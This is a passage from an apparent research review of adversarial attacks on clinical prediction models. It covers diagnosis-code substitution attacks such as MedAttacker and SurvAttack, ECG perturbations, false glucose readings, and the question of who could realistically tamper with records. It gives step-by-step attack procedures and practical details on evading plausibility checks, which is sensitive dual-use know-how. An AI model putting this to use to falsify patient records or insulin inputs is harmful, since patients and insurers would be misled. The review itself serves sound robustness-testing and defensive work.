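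Two diagnosis codes can be close together in a classification and still contradict each other medically when they appear in the same record. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have neighbouring codes (250.01 and 250.00) but almost never occur in the same patient. The codes for open and closed hip fractures are also neighbours, but a broken hip can't be both.

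### LAVA and the limits of step-by-step search

The first attack on coded histories was apparently LAVA, which An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. It is mainly a white-box method. It uses the attention weights of the model under attack and a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each code affects the output, to select which code to change at which visit. It is designed to keep both the number of changes and the chance of detection low.

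LAVA cut the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of patients who have the outcome. If that share were 10%, an AUPR of 0.08 would mean the attacked model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, later ran LAVA against RETAIN. On MIMIC-III, RETAIN's accuracy in predicting death fell from 81% to 43%. On a Chinese data set with 62 examination and test items per patient, its accuracy in predicting hypertension fell from 73% to 44%. The second data set has roughly equal numbers of patients with and without hypertension, so 44% is a little worse than tossing a coin. (They also quote An and colleagues' result as a drop in accuracy from 50% to 8%, but those figures are AUPR and can't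 be compared with accuracy.)

They mainly wanted to detect attacks. They computed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, for original and altered records, and trained a small network to tell the two kinds of record apart. It was right 77% of the time on MIMIC-III, but altered records would presumably be rare in practice. If one record in 1,000 were altered and the detector made errors equally often on both kinds, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct.

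LAVA's success doesn't reveal how close it comes to the best possible attack. Wang, Han and colleagues approach this question through a property called weak submodularity. Write $g(S)$ for how far a set of edits $S$ moves the score in the attacker's favour. The submodularity ratio compares the gains from edits made one at a time with the gain from making them together:

$$\gamma=\min_{L,S}\frac{\sum_{c\in S}\big[g(L\cup\{c\})-g(L)\big]}{g(L\cup S)-g(L)}.$$

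Here $L$ is the set of edits already made. A greedy search always takes the best next edit. In the general theory, if extra edits never hurt the attacker, this search achieves at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible result, which is 63% for $\gamma=1$ and 39% for $\gamma=0.5$. In the example with two heart failure codes, $\gamma$ is zero, so the guaranteed share is also zero.

Wang, Han and colleagues connect how easily a classifier can be attacked to its regularity, which is roughly how smoothly its output responds to changes. They propose an attack based on orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal processing technique that adds the most promising entry at each step and readjusts all the entries chosen so far. Their experiments included health records. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) combines the same technique with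 a bandit search, which divides a limited number of trials among the options according to how well each has done.

This theory helps anyone testing a clinical model interpret a failed greedy attack. The failure is some evidence of robustness if the edits have nearly additive effects on the network, but hardly any if the effects depend heavily on how edits are combined. A developer could estimate how additive the effects are by comparing single edits with pairs of edits on a sample of records.

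### How MedAttacker chooses its changes

Muchao Ye, Junyu Luo and colleagues built MedAttacker for black-box attacks because, they argue, companies train risk models on private data and offer only the predictions through a cloud service. The method depends on small changes in the predicted risk, so an attacker who sees only "high risk" or "low risk" couldn't use it as designed.

Write $F$ for the predicted risk, $V$ for the whole history, $v_t$ for visit $t$ and $c_i$ for a code. The attack works as follows:

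1. It submits the history one visit at a time and records how much each visit changes the risk. This is the visit's contribution score, $\xi_t=F(v_1,\dots,v_t)-F(v_1,\dots,v_{t-1})$.
2. It removes each code in turn from the full history. The resulting fall in risk is the code's saliency score, $F(V)-F(V-c_i)$.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws a visit at random according to them, and then draws a code within that visit.
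4. It tries up to ten other codes from the same diagnostic category in place of the chosen one and keeps the substitute that changes the risk most.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the label flips or it has made five changes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the probabilities, so that choices followed by large changes in risk become more likely in the next round.

Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 with no visits, 0.15 after the first visit, 0.40 after the second and 0.70 after the third. The visits contribute 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, so the attack has a 50% chance of starting with the third visit. If that visit has two codes, and removing them separately lowers the risk by 0.10 and 0.02, the attack picks the first code in 83% of those cases. It therefore begins with that code about 42% of the time, but it can still try the others. A purely greedy method would always start with the same code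 and could get stuck there.

The printed formula for step 4 picks the substitute with the largest increase in risk, which works for a patient the model classifies as healthy. For a patient predicted to become ill, the attacker needs the largest decrease, so anyone reimplementing the method has to reverse the sign.

Testing visits and codes separately can also underrate codes for chronic conditions. These codes recur from visit to visit, so removing one mention may barely change the predicted risk, and the code gets a low saliency score. The random draws can still find these codes, though it may take many rounds. A history with 20 visits and 85 codes needs more than 100 queries for the initial scores, and each round of five substitutions can add another 50. A company could make this attack harder by limiting queries about nearly identical patients.

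### What five changed codes can do

Ye and colleagues attacked RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet on insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. SAnD is a transformer, which processes all visits together and uses attention to weigh them against one another. HiTANet also uses the time between visits. The attacker could change five codes and had access to at most 20 visits, about half the average history.

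The table gives the share of all test patients whose correct prediction the attack flipped, with the result of random changes in brackets:

| Disease (test patients) | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (1,848) | 23.05% (1.62%) | 8.98% (0.97%) | 3.46% (0.38%) |
| Kidney disease (1,686) | 21.89% (1.25%) | 8.84% (0.59%) | 12.93% (1.90%) |
| Dementia (1,431) | 26.83% (1.68%) | 14.68% (1.26%) | 4.40% (0.70%) |

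The gap between the two figures in each cell is the best evidence that these networks have specific weak points. Testing HiTANet with random code errors would show that it withstands more than 98% of them, but would miss the changes that flip almost a quarter of its heart failure predictions.

MedAttacker attacks only correct predictions, but Ye and colleagues divide the number it flips by the size of the whole test set. This makes the rates look lower than they would in a study like that of Sun and colleagues, who attacked only correctly classified records. If HiTANet were right for 80% of the heart failure patients, the attack would have flipped about 29% of its correct predictions. The actual percentage can't be calculated because Ye and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the three networks before the attack. Without those accuracies, it is also unclear whether a low rate means that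 a network is robust or merely unresponsive to its input. A model that predicts "healthy" for everyone would be right for the three quarters of patients without the disease, and no attack could flip its predictions.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more freedom, though with diminishing returns. Against HiTANet on heart failure, raising the limit on changes from 5 to 15 increased the success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at 5 but letting the attacker choose from the whole history, up to 40 visits, helped about as much, increasing the rate to 31.33%.

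Choosing the substitute carefully matters more than the other parts of the design. Without that step, the success rate against HiTANet fell to 18.02%. It fell to 20.83% when the attack no longer chose a visit before a code, and only to 22.19% with equal starting probabilities. Taking the order of visits into account in the starting scores, which Ye and colleagues stress, contributed less than one percentage point.

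PWWS, an attack that other researchers designed for text, did better than MedAttacker in three of the nine cases, including SAnD on kidney disease, where PWWS reached 14.18%. A developer should therefore run several attacks and count a patient as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

Against RETAIN, LAVA succeeded on 12.34% of heart failure patients, 10.85% of kidney patients and 11.39% of dementia patients. It beat MedAttacker on the first two, as expected of an attack with access to the gradients, but lost on dementia by more than three percentage points. Ye and colleagues suspect that the small dementia data set led to inaccurate gradients, but its 9,540 patients aren't many fewer than the 11,240 in the kidney data. Whatever the cause, LAVA missed adversarial examples that MedAttacker found with less information, so here too, its failures are weak evidence of robustness.

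LAVA's rates here are also far below the 38-point loss of accuracy that Watson and Al Moubayed measured with the same attack on MIMIC-III. The data sets and prediction tasks differ, and the number of changes allowed may differ too, so no single number describes how vulnerable RETAIN is.

### A patient whose heart failure risk fell from 0.70 to 0.33

One heart failure patient had six recorded visits, and HiTANet correctly predicted the disease with a score of 0.70. MedAttacker changed three codes and the score fell to 0.33, which flipped the prediction:

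| Visit | Original code | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, a neck pain syndrome |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis |

This is more troubling than a changed sodium value, which may justify a different prediction. Recording lower back pain as neck pain, or a chronic lung disease under a neighbouring code, should hardly affect the risk of heart failure. The change in the alcohol code is more meaningful, and Ye and colleagues don't show how much each substitution contributed. But it's hard to think of a medical reason why the three together should halve the score.

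The altered history isn't quite coherent. Visits 3 and 4 still contain the original code for alcohol abuse, so the patient is now in remission at the second visit and abusing alcohol again at the next two. That can happen to a real person, but the attack doesn't check substitutes against the codes in other visits. It requires each substitute to come from the same category as the original code.

Such substitutions also happen without an attacker. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that hospitals undercode, upcode and miscode diagnoses, and that a code may stand for a condition the doctor was only considering. Usually several codes identify the same disease, so a model whose predictions depend on which one a clerk picked has a problem even in ordinary use.

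A likely cause is that the network learns a separate set of numbers for each code. The heart failure data have 8,692 different codes but only 12,320 patients, so many codes must be rare, and the network has few examples to teach it that two of them mean nearly the same thing. MedAttacker tries several neighbours and keeps the one with the largest effect, so it tends to pick codes whose values were learned badly.

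Developers could partly defend against this attack by giving the network the broad diagnostic category instead of the exact code. If they used the same categories as MedAttacker, the network would receive identical input before and after every substitution, so the attack would never succeed. However, the network would lose detail, because a category may combine conditions with different risks, and an attacker could still add, remove or replace whole categories. Ye and colleagues didn't test this defense, but it would be an easy way to block one kind of attack if it barely reduced accuracy on ordinary patients.

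### Are transformers harder to attack?

In the 2021 preprint, Ye and colleagues advise developers to build risk models from transformers. Against the transformer SAnD, the attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of patients for both heart failure and dementia. Against the recurrent network RETAIN, it succeeded on 8.98% for heart failure and 14.68% for dementia. They attribute the gap to errors that can build up as a recurrent network moves from step to step, whereas a transformer processes the visits in parallel.

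Their own kidney results contradict the advice, since the attack flipped 218 predictions by SAnD and only 149 by RETAIN. With 1,686 test patients, that difference is too large to be explained by which patients happened to be in the test set. Five of the seven attacks they tried, including random changes, were more successful against SAnD than against RETAIN on this disease. The version of *MedAttacker* published in 2022 has the same results without the recommendation.

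HiTANet also counts against it. Largely the same group designed this network around a time-aware transformer, and it was the easiest to attack on all three diseases. The other network in the study with transformer components was the hardest to attack for heart failure and dementia.

The explanation about accumulating errors doesn't fit RETAIN especially well either. Its recurrent networks only set the weights in a sum over all visits, so a code can affect the prediction without passing through a long chain of updates. A changed code can still disturb those weights, but it can also disturb the attention weights in a transformer.

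HiTANet's use of time is another possible explanation for its weakness, but the MedAttacker results don't isolate that effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that the attack does well against HiTANet by finding the visits that contribute most to what the network learns about timing. However, MedAttacker changed codes and left the dates alone, and HiTANet differs from the other networks in much more than its time inputs. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train HiTANet with and without elapsed times, check that both versions are about equally accurate, and attack them with the same budget. Repeating the training several times would also help, since a single run can produce an unusually fragile or robust network.

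The evidence doesn't yet support choosing either type of network for its robustness. A hospital would learn more from attacking the models it is considering, using its own patients' records.

### SurvAttack and the ranking of patients

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked survival models, which predict how long it will be until an event happens, in this case acute kidney injury. The data came from 77,809 patients of a university medical centre between 2009 and 2021. About 84% of these patients were censored, meaning that their records ended without an observed kidney injury and what happened afterwards is unknown.

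The usual measure of such a model is the concordance index, or c-index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

SurvAttack can add and remove codes as well as replace them. To find plausible additions and substitutes, it looks for codes that share a parent with the original in the ICD-9 classification, or in the equivalent system for drugs. It keeps only those that occur alongside the original code in at least 75% of cases, which excludes pairs like type 1 and type 2 diabetes. This rule is sensible for adding codes but odd for replacing them, because two diagnoses that usually appear together are more likely to complement each other than to mean the same thing.

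Each possible edit then gets a score,

$$h=\Delta F\cdot e^{\lambda\,SI},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in predicted survival time and $SI$ is the similarity between the edited record and the original. Take $\lambda=10$ and two invented edits. One changes the prediction by 0.8 with a similarity of 0.93, and the other changes it by 0.5 with a similarity of 0.99. The second scores about 14% higher and goes first, despite its smaller effect. The attack works through the list, keeps edits that move the prediction the right way, and rejects any that would bring the overall similarity below 0.90.

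The results look devastating:

| Model | C-index before | All patients attacked | Only patients with observed kidney injury attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.149 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.059 | 0.273 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.069 | 0.142 |

At a c-index of 0.057, DeepSurv's ranking is almost exactly backwards. Random edits to all patients' records reduced its c-index only to 0.564. The attacker doesn't need to alter every patient's records. Of the 3,549 patients in the test, 565 had an observed kidney injury, and editing only their records reduced DeepSurv's c-index to 0.089.

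But Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues gave the attacker information that a real attacker would rarely have. The attack pushes censored patients towards shorter predicted times and those with a kidney injury towards longer ones, so the attacker has to know in advance who will develop the condition. The attack also uses the true order of their survival times. The researchers suggest that an attacker might know how urgent cases are from a doctor's early judgement or an earlier accurate model, but these could give only a rough order. A developer has the outcomes of past patients on file, so the experiment is a reasonable stress test, but it is a much less reasonable forecast of what an intruder could achieve.

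The low c-index also depends on which pairs it compares. Up to 91% of the pairs match one of the 565 patients with a kidney injury with one of the 2,984 censored patients, so reversing the order of these two groups is enough to ruin the overall score. When the test included only patients with an observed injury, the effect was much smaller, with DeepSurv's c-index falling from 0.550 to 0.413 and CoxCC's from 0.549 to 0.455. (For the other two models, the published columns appear to be swapped, since figures that should be identical before the attack differ.) The procedure as printed may partly explain the smaller effect. It takes these patients from the shortest true survival time to the longest and pushes each prediction above the previous one, which would put them in the correct order if it fully succeeded.

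The similarity threshold allows a lot of editing. In the worked example, a patient had 44 codes over five visits, and the attack removed two, replaced four and added five. The altered record still had a similarity of 0.96, but CoxCC's predicted survival time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, against a true value of 6.86. The similarity measure comes from another neural network, trained to predict survival, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues don't report asking doctors whether the altered records looked genuine.

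The attack most often added code 410, for a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of the attacks. This is a major change to a patient's record, since Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. A model that predicts an earlier injury after someone adds this code is responding correctly to a false record. MedAttacker's swap of one lung disease code for another is a better test of fragility, because the right prediction should stay about the same.

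SurvAttack made 63% of its additions and more than half of its other edits in the last of the five visits. Sun and colleagues found a similar concentration on recent hours, but here the last visit may just contain more codes, as it did in the worked example, where it had 34 of the 44. None of the four survival models is a recurrent network in its standard form, so the results don't show how an LSTM or RETAIN would perform on this task.

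### Newer models and more realistic edits

A brief search found no attack on coded histories newer than SurvAttack, and none on the larger transformers that researchers now pretrain on health records. SAnD and HiTANet date from 2018 and 2020. Pretraining on many more patients might teach a network that neighbouring codes mean similar things, which would make substitutions less effective. Running MedAttacker on such a model before and after training it on a particular prediction task would test this directly.

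*The Ontological Attack Surface* (2026) argues instead that, for clinical AI that relies on administrative data, the attacks to worry about follow the ways codes already misrepresent a patient's condition. An attacker can deliberately exploit each of these distortions. For example, undercoding corresponds to removing a diagnosis, and upcoding to replacing it with a more serious one.

A hospital could set a better limit on code attacks than "five changes" or "similarity above 0.90" by having experts recode a sample of its records and measuring how often they replace one code with another. Rare substitutions would count more toward the limit than common ones. Swapping one code for chronic lung disease for another would then count far less than adding a code for a heart attack that never happened. If a model's predictions flipped after only common substitutions, the hospital would know that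 ordinary coding errors could flip them too.

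## Who could alter a record, and would the change look real?

Doctors, hospitals and billing staff can easily alter records, and they have a financial reason to, since diagnosis codes affect what insurers pay. An outsider who wants to hurt a patient has less use for an adversarial example, because anyone with enough access to change the record usually has simpler ways to do harm. Whether an altered record would look real depends on who or what checks it, and many published attacks had to pass only loose checks.

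The argument that adversarial examples are a security threat in medicine needs four premises:

1. Somebody gains if the prediction changes.
2. That person can alter the model's input.
3. They know enough about the model to find a change that works.
4. Nobody notices the change in time.

All four conditions have to hold for the same person. It is easy to exaggerate the threat by combining an insurance fraudster's motive with a hacker's access and the knowledge of a researcher who has the model's weights.

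### Who would gain

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, find the clearest motives for an attack in American health insurance, where doctors and hospitals want higher payments than insurers want to make. Insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to spot unjustified ones.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry, but some legal billing practices resemble an adversarial attack more closely than fraud does. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended listing the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension. Every code on the revised claim is true and the patient is the same, yet the insurer's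 decision changes. This fits the definition of an adversarial example better than many laboratory attacks do, because the edit clearly does not change the correct answer.

Someone might also alter a record out of kindness. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid that an insurer's risk model would refuse. The doctor could add phrases or codes, selected by an algorithm, that guarantee approval. Drug companies might be tempted to alter patients' data after treatment if regulators began to judge trials by algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, an earlier preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), describes how an insurer could alter mildly abnormal eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

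These motives concern payments, prescriptions and drug approvals, and don't necessarily apply to a model that predicts death in intensive care. A hospital could benefit from inflated risk predictions if regulators compare its actual deaths with its predicted deaths, because the same number of deaths looks better if the patients seemed sicker on arrival. A doctor competing to get a patient an intensive-care bed might also want that patient's risk score to be higher. Both motives are plausible, but the evidence about billing fraud doesn't show that anyone acts on them.

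### Who has the access and the knowledge

| Who | What they can change | Possible aim | A simpler way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or coder | Codes and typed values, before software fills the gaps | Payment, or approval of a treatment | Bill for something that never happened |
| Intruder in a hospital's systems | Potentially any stored value, including filled-in ones | Harm or extortion | Change a drug order, or the prediction itself |
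| Someone interfering with a patient's device | Readings from that device | Harm to one person | Depends on what else they can reach |
| Patient | Readings from their own sensor, and their answers to questions | A treatment or a cheaper policy | Lie about symptoms |

A medical coder could make the kind of substitution MedAttacker uses, replacing one diagnosis with another from the same category. The 2018 attack by Sun and colleagues would be much harder to carry out by typing into the record. It changed individual values after software had filled in the missing ones, so an attacker would need access to the data between the record system and the model. Someone with that access could probably overwrite the prediction instead.

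Connected devices offer other routes. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, examined 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by late 2022. For several of them, they found known security weaknesses in compatible sensors or other connected equipment, some exploitable over the internet and others only from nearby. The survey doesn't demonstrate attacks on the 20 products. The researchers sometimes had to guess which algorithm a product used, and they caution that a published attack on a type of algorithm doesn't prove that a particular device is vulnerable.

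Keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection. In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as the target, altered images to fool it, and then tested the target on those images. The target's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on photographs of skin lesions. Attacks with full access to the target reduced both to zero. These results are for image classifiers, and a real attacker would also have to guess the architecture, although medical imaging groups tend to use the same few.

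Billing staff can learn about a model through what is in effect a black-box attack with a very long delay between queries. An insurer answers every claim, so over months a large practice can find out which combinations of codes get paid.

### Has anyone done it?

The documented cases of altered clinical data in this literature come from billing. Finlayson and colleagues call upcoding rampant, and they cite evidence that some doctors exaggerate anaesthesia times to raise their income. But in March 2019 they wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a blood glucose management system. The later attacks described below are all research experiments, not recorded attacks on clinical models in use.

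Elnawawy and colleagues point to security breaches in other devices, such as pacemakers. Their examples are a large recall prompted by the risk of hacking and former US Vice President Dick Cheney's decision to have his pacemaker's wireless function switched off. Both show that people took the danger seriously, but neither involved an attack on a patient.

The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary mistake. About six in ten of the death predictions made by Sun and colleagues' LSTM were wrong without any attack, so one more false alarm would hardly make anyone suspicious.

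### Why not do harm more directly?

The strongest objection to the security argument is that anyone who can edit a record can harm patients more directly than by fooling a model. An intruder with write access to a hospital's records could delete a penicillin allergy or multiply a drug dose by ten. An adversarial example harms a patient only if the prediction flips, somebody acts on it, and the action causes harm. Suppose an edit flips the prediction half the time, staff act on three in ten flipped predictions, and one in ten of those actions causes harm. The attacker then succeeds in 1.5% of attempts, after far more work than it takes to change a dose.

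One reply is that small edits are harder to detect. A record with a missing allergy is plainly false, and a severe reaction would probably lead to an investigation. A sodium value that is off by 0.6 mmol/L would pass almost any review. This matters to an attacker who wants to stay hidden or to repeat the attack on many patients, but a single determined attacker would probably accept some risk of discovery in return for a method that works.

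Fraud is a better answer to the objection, because the fraudster wants money and has no interest in hurting anybody. The target is the insurer's decision, which a plausible code is enough to change. Finlayson and colleagues describe how this could escalate. If an insurer wants an image of a mole before it pays for surgery, a dishonest clinic might first submit an image of another patient's mole. The insurer could respond by checking that the image belongs to the right patient, since skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic could then alter the right patient's image imperceptibly. It could choose borderline cases, in which experts disagree anyway, so that a human reviewer would have trouble proving fraud.

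Another reply is that some attackers can reach only one part of a system. *GlucOS* (2024), which describes a secure design for automated insulin delivery, considers an attacker who can't touch the sensor or the pump but serves the user calculated amounts of carbohydrate in a restaurant. The carbohydrate changes the user's real blood glucose, which in turn changes the insulin commands. This example supports the objection more than it weakens it, because a person who controls somebody's food has more reliable ways to harm them.

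The objection largely holds for sabotage inside a hospital, but not for billing fraud. For medical devices, it depends on whether the attacker can reach the sensor but not the part that delivers treatment.

### What makes an altered record look real

People can notice tampering because a record looks wrong or because it differs from an earlier copy. To help with the second check, Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from the data, at the moment of measurement. If someone later edited a stored sodium value, the hash computed from the record would no longer match the stored one. But this method wouldn't detect a false diagnosis that a coder typed in, or a reading that somebody altered before the system stored it, so it protects least against the people with the best-documented motive.

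If there is no trustworthy copy, the contents of the record have to give the change away. Researchers use several kinds of constraint to make an attack avoid this. The simplest is a range limit, which rejects a heart rate of 400. Relations between variables are harder to satisfy. To respect the link between blood pH, bicarbonate and PaCO2, for example, an attack has to recalculate the pH whenever it changes PaCO2. If $C$ is PaCO2, bicarbonate stays fixed and $z$ is the model's score, the effect of changing $C$ becomes

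$$\frac{dz}{dC}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial C}-\frac{0.434}{C}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathrm{pH}}.$$

At a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg, each extra mmHg lowers the pH by about 0.011. If these two changes push the network's output in opposite directions, much of the effect cancels out.

Attackers can also learn constraints from data. A model trained on real records can score how typical an altered record is, and the attacker then discards altered records with low scores. SurvAttack's rule about which codes occur together is a simple version of this.

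A record can pass checks for out-of-range values and sudden jumps without being genuine. *EHR2Path* (2025) compares real patient records with the output of its model, which generates patients' likely future records. In the intensive-care vital signs, range violations occurred at a rate of 0.28% in the generated records and 1.69% in the real ones. The rates of sudden jumps between one time point and the next were 0.08% and 0.98%. Real patients, especially very sick ones, have unusual values, so a hospital that tightened its limits to catch attackers would reject more genuine measurements from the patients who most need attention.

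*ConformalShift* (2026) introduces an attack on heart monitoring that reorders events, and range limits on individual values do not protect against it.

### Smooth changes to a heart tracing

Smoothness is the most convincing realism constraint so far, because researchers have tested it on specialists. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classified short recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. Standard attacks gave the curve small square steps that no heart produces.

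Han and colleagues therefore passed the perturbation through a set of weighted averages before adding it:

$$x'=x+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta * K_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the raw perturbation, the star means a moving weighted average, and each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights covering between 5 and 19 neighbouring points. If $\theta$ alternates between +10 and −10, the values nearly cancel when averaged and the curve hardly changes. If it stays at +10 for a long stretch, the change remains. The attack adjusts $\theta$ with the averaging already in place, so it searches for slow changes that fool the network. Smoothing a finished perturbation instead could remove the details that made it work.

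The method changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged on average that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. When asked to tell the altered recordings from the originals, they succeeded 95% of the time with the standard attack and 62% with the smooth one, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 pairs per specialist, 62% is unlikely to be chance, so they could probably see some of the smooth attack's changes.

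In a smaller test for *ECGadv* (2019), cardiologists gave every altered ECG the same label as its original. Both studies suggest that specialists can miss a change when they look at the curve.

Making such a change through a real sensor may be harder. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built hardware that injected altered heartbeats into sensor readings. It changed the diagnosis in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison with the 74%, but the result suggests that an attack that works on stored files may not work on a patient.

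Smoothness also suits an ECG better than it suits most intensive-care data. A laboratory value measured twice a day, for example, does not form a continuous curve. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on how fast creatinine or sodium can plausibly change between two blood samples.

### What constraints do to success rates

Attacks can often succeed even under medical constraints. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tested attacks on a non-recurrent model that chooses health questions one at a time and predicts whether a person will die within four years. The attacks had to satisfy 247 rules about plausible ranges, correlations and medical conditions. On 1,000 people the model had classified correctly, average success rates ranged from 33.1% for the fast gradient sign method to 64.7% for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

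These averages cover seven sizes of change, some of them unrealistically large. The answers were scaled from −1 to 1, so the largest change, 2.0, could turn any answer into any other. Liu gives the example of a 20-year-old becoming a 60-year-old. The lowest rates for the two methods, about 18% and 37%, are better guides to what small changes can do. The abstract reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible samples, but this figure is the share of experimental configurations (41 of 42) that passed an initial range check.

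Some of the rules are also questionable because real patients can fail them. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude many people with ordinary hypertension. Another requires a person with diabetes to have clearly raised glucose, although treatment often brings it down. An altered record can also satisfy rules like these and still look odd to a doctor.

To find out what constraints cost an attacker, researchers have to run the same attack with and without them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, did this with a model that detects intrusions into computer networks, using 1,000 records. The table shows how often each attack changed the model's answer:

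| Attack | Without validity rules | With validity rules |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM, designed for tables | not applicable | 89.2% |

Without the rules, the first two attacks produced nonsensical values. In the HopSkipJump results, entries that should have been 0 or 1 reached 247,739. Enforcing the rules sharply reduced the success of both attacks. A2PM, which followed the rules from the start, outperformed them all.

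A constraint can't improve the best possible attack, because the attacker could already use every record that satisfies it. A2PM's high rate must therefore come from a better search. Silva and colleagues applied the rules to the other two attacks only after each had finished, which can easily undo a successful change. The same problem is likely to arise in clinical research. If someone adds medical rules to Sun and colleagues' attack and it then fails, the rules may simply have made the search less effective. The percentages themselves don't carry over to medicine, because the intrusion data had only four features and didn't describe patients.

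### False glucose readings and insulin doses

A changed input to a recurrent network could affect treatment most directly in glucose forecasting. People with type 1 diabetes can wear a sensor that reports their glucose every few minutes, and software can use a forecast to recommend insulin. Too much insulin can kill, and as *GlucOS* points out, nobody can remove it from the body.

Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sequence both forwards and backwards. They used stored data from six people, covering eight weeks each, and assumed that an attacker could intercept and change the sensor's readings. The aim was to make the network forecast high glucose when the person's glucose was really normal or low. The altered readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. Success varied widely between patients:

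| True state | Fasting, lowest and highest patient | After a meal, lowest and highest patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 67.4% and 100% | 44.2% and 97.9% |
| Low glucose | 72.4% and 100% | 28.0% and 100% |

These figures are weak evidence of whether the LSTM is fragile. The attacker reports high glucose and the network forecasts high glucose, which is what it should do with those readings. A forecaster that just repeated the latest reading would fail every time the attacker changed that reading. A low success rate isn't necessarily good either, because the network may also miss genuine high glucose.

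The changes aren't very realistic. The limits allow a jump from 90 to 200 mg/dL between readings five minutes apart, or 22 mg/dL per minute, which is far faster than blood glucose normally changes. A simple check on the rate of change would catch such a jump.

Elnawawy and colleagues also didn't calculate any insulin doses, though they say the forecast errors would cause a potentially fatal overdose. The step from forecast to dose isn't straightforward. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) reports that several forecasting models produced poor doses in simulations even when they predicted the direction of insulin's effect fairly well. *ReLUSyn* (2021) considers an attacker who targets the dose itself, making an artificial pancreas repeatedly choose doses just below the permitted maximum, so a limit on single doses wouldn't stop the attack. However, the controller in that study is a small non-recurrent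 network.

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to 12 patients and tested whether three anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual data, would catch the false readings. MAD-GAN caught every altered reading, whether they trained it on all 12 patients or on the three who were hardest to attack. When they trained the two simpler detectors on those three patients, the share of altered readings caught rose by 27.5% and 16.8% in relative terms.

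A detector can achieve perfect detection by flagging every reading, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. The attack was also not designed to evade the detectors. One of the simpler detectors missed more false readings in a patient whose glucose was often abnormal, presumably because another high value was not unusual for that patient. People whose diabetes is hardest to control may therefore get the least protection from this kind of check.

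A more informative test would keep each altered reading within the sensor's usual error and limit how fast the readings can change. The attacker would know about the detector and try to avoid it, and a simulated patient would receive the resulting insulin doses. If small, gradual errors still led to a dangerous dose, the developer would have to fix the system's response whether or not anyone ever attacked a patient.

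## Do these models also fail when nobody attacks them?

These models also fail in ordinary care, where typing errors, late test results, new treatment habits and unusual patients all change their inputs. Attacks expose predictions that change when they should stay the same, but in ordinary care it may be more dangerous when a patient gets much worse and the predicted risk hardly changes. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in LSTMs trained on intensive-care records. Its headline result, that the models missed 66% of injuries, depends on labels that doctors mostly didn't check, but some of its findings still hold without those labels.

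### How inputs change without an attacker

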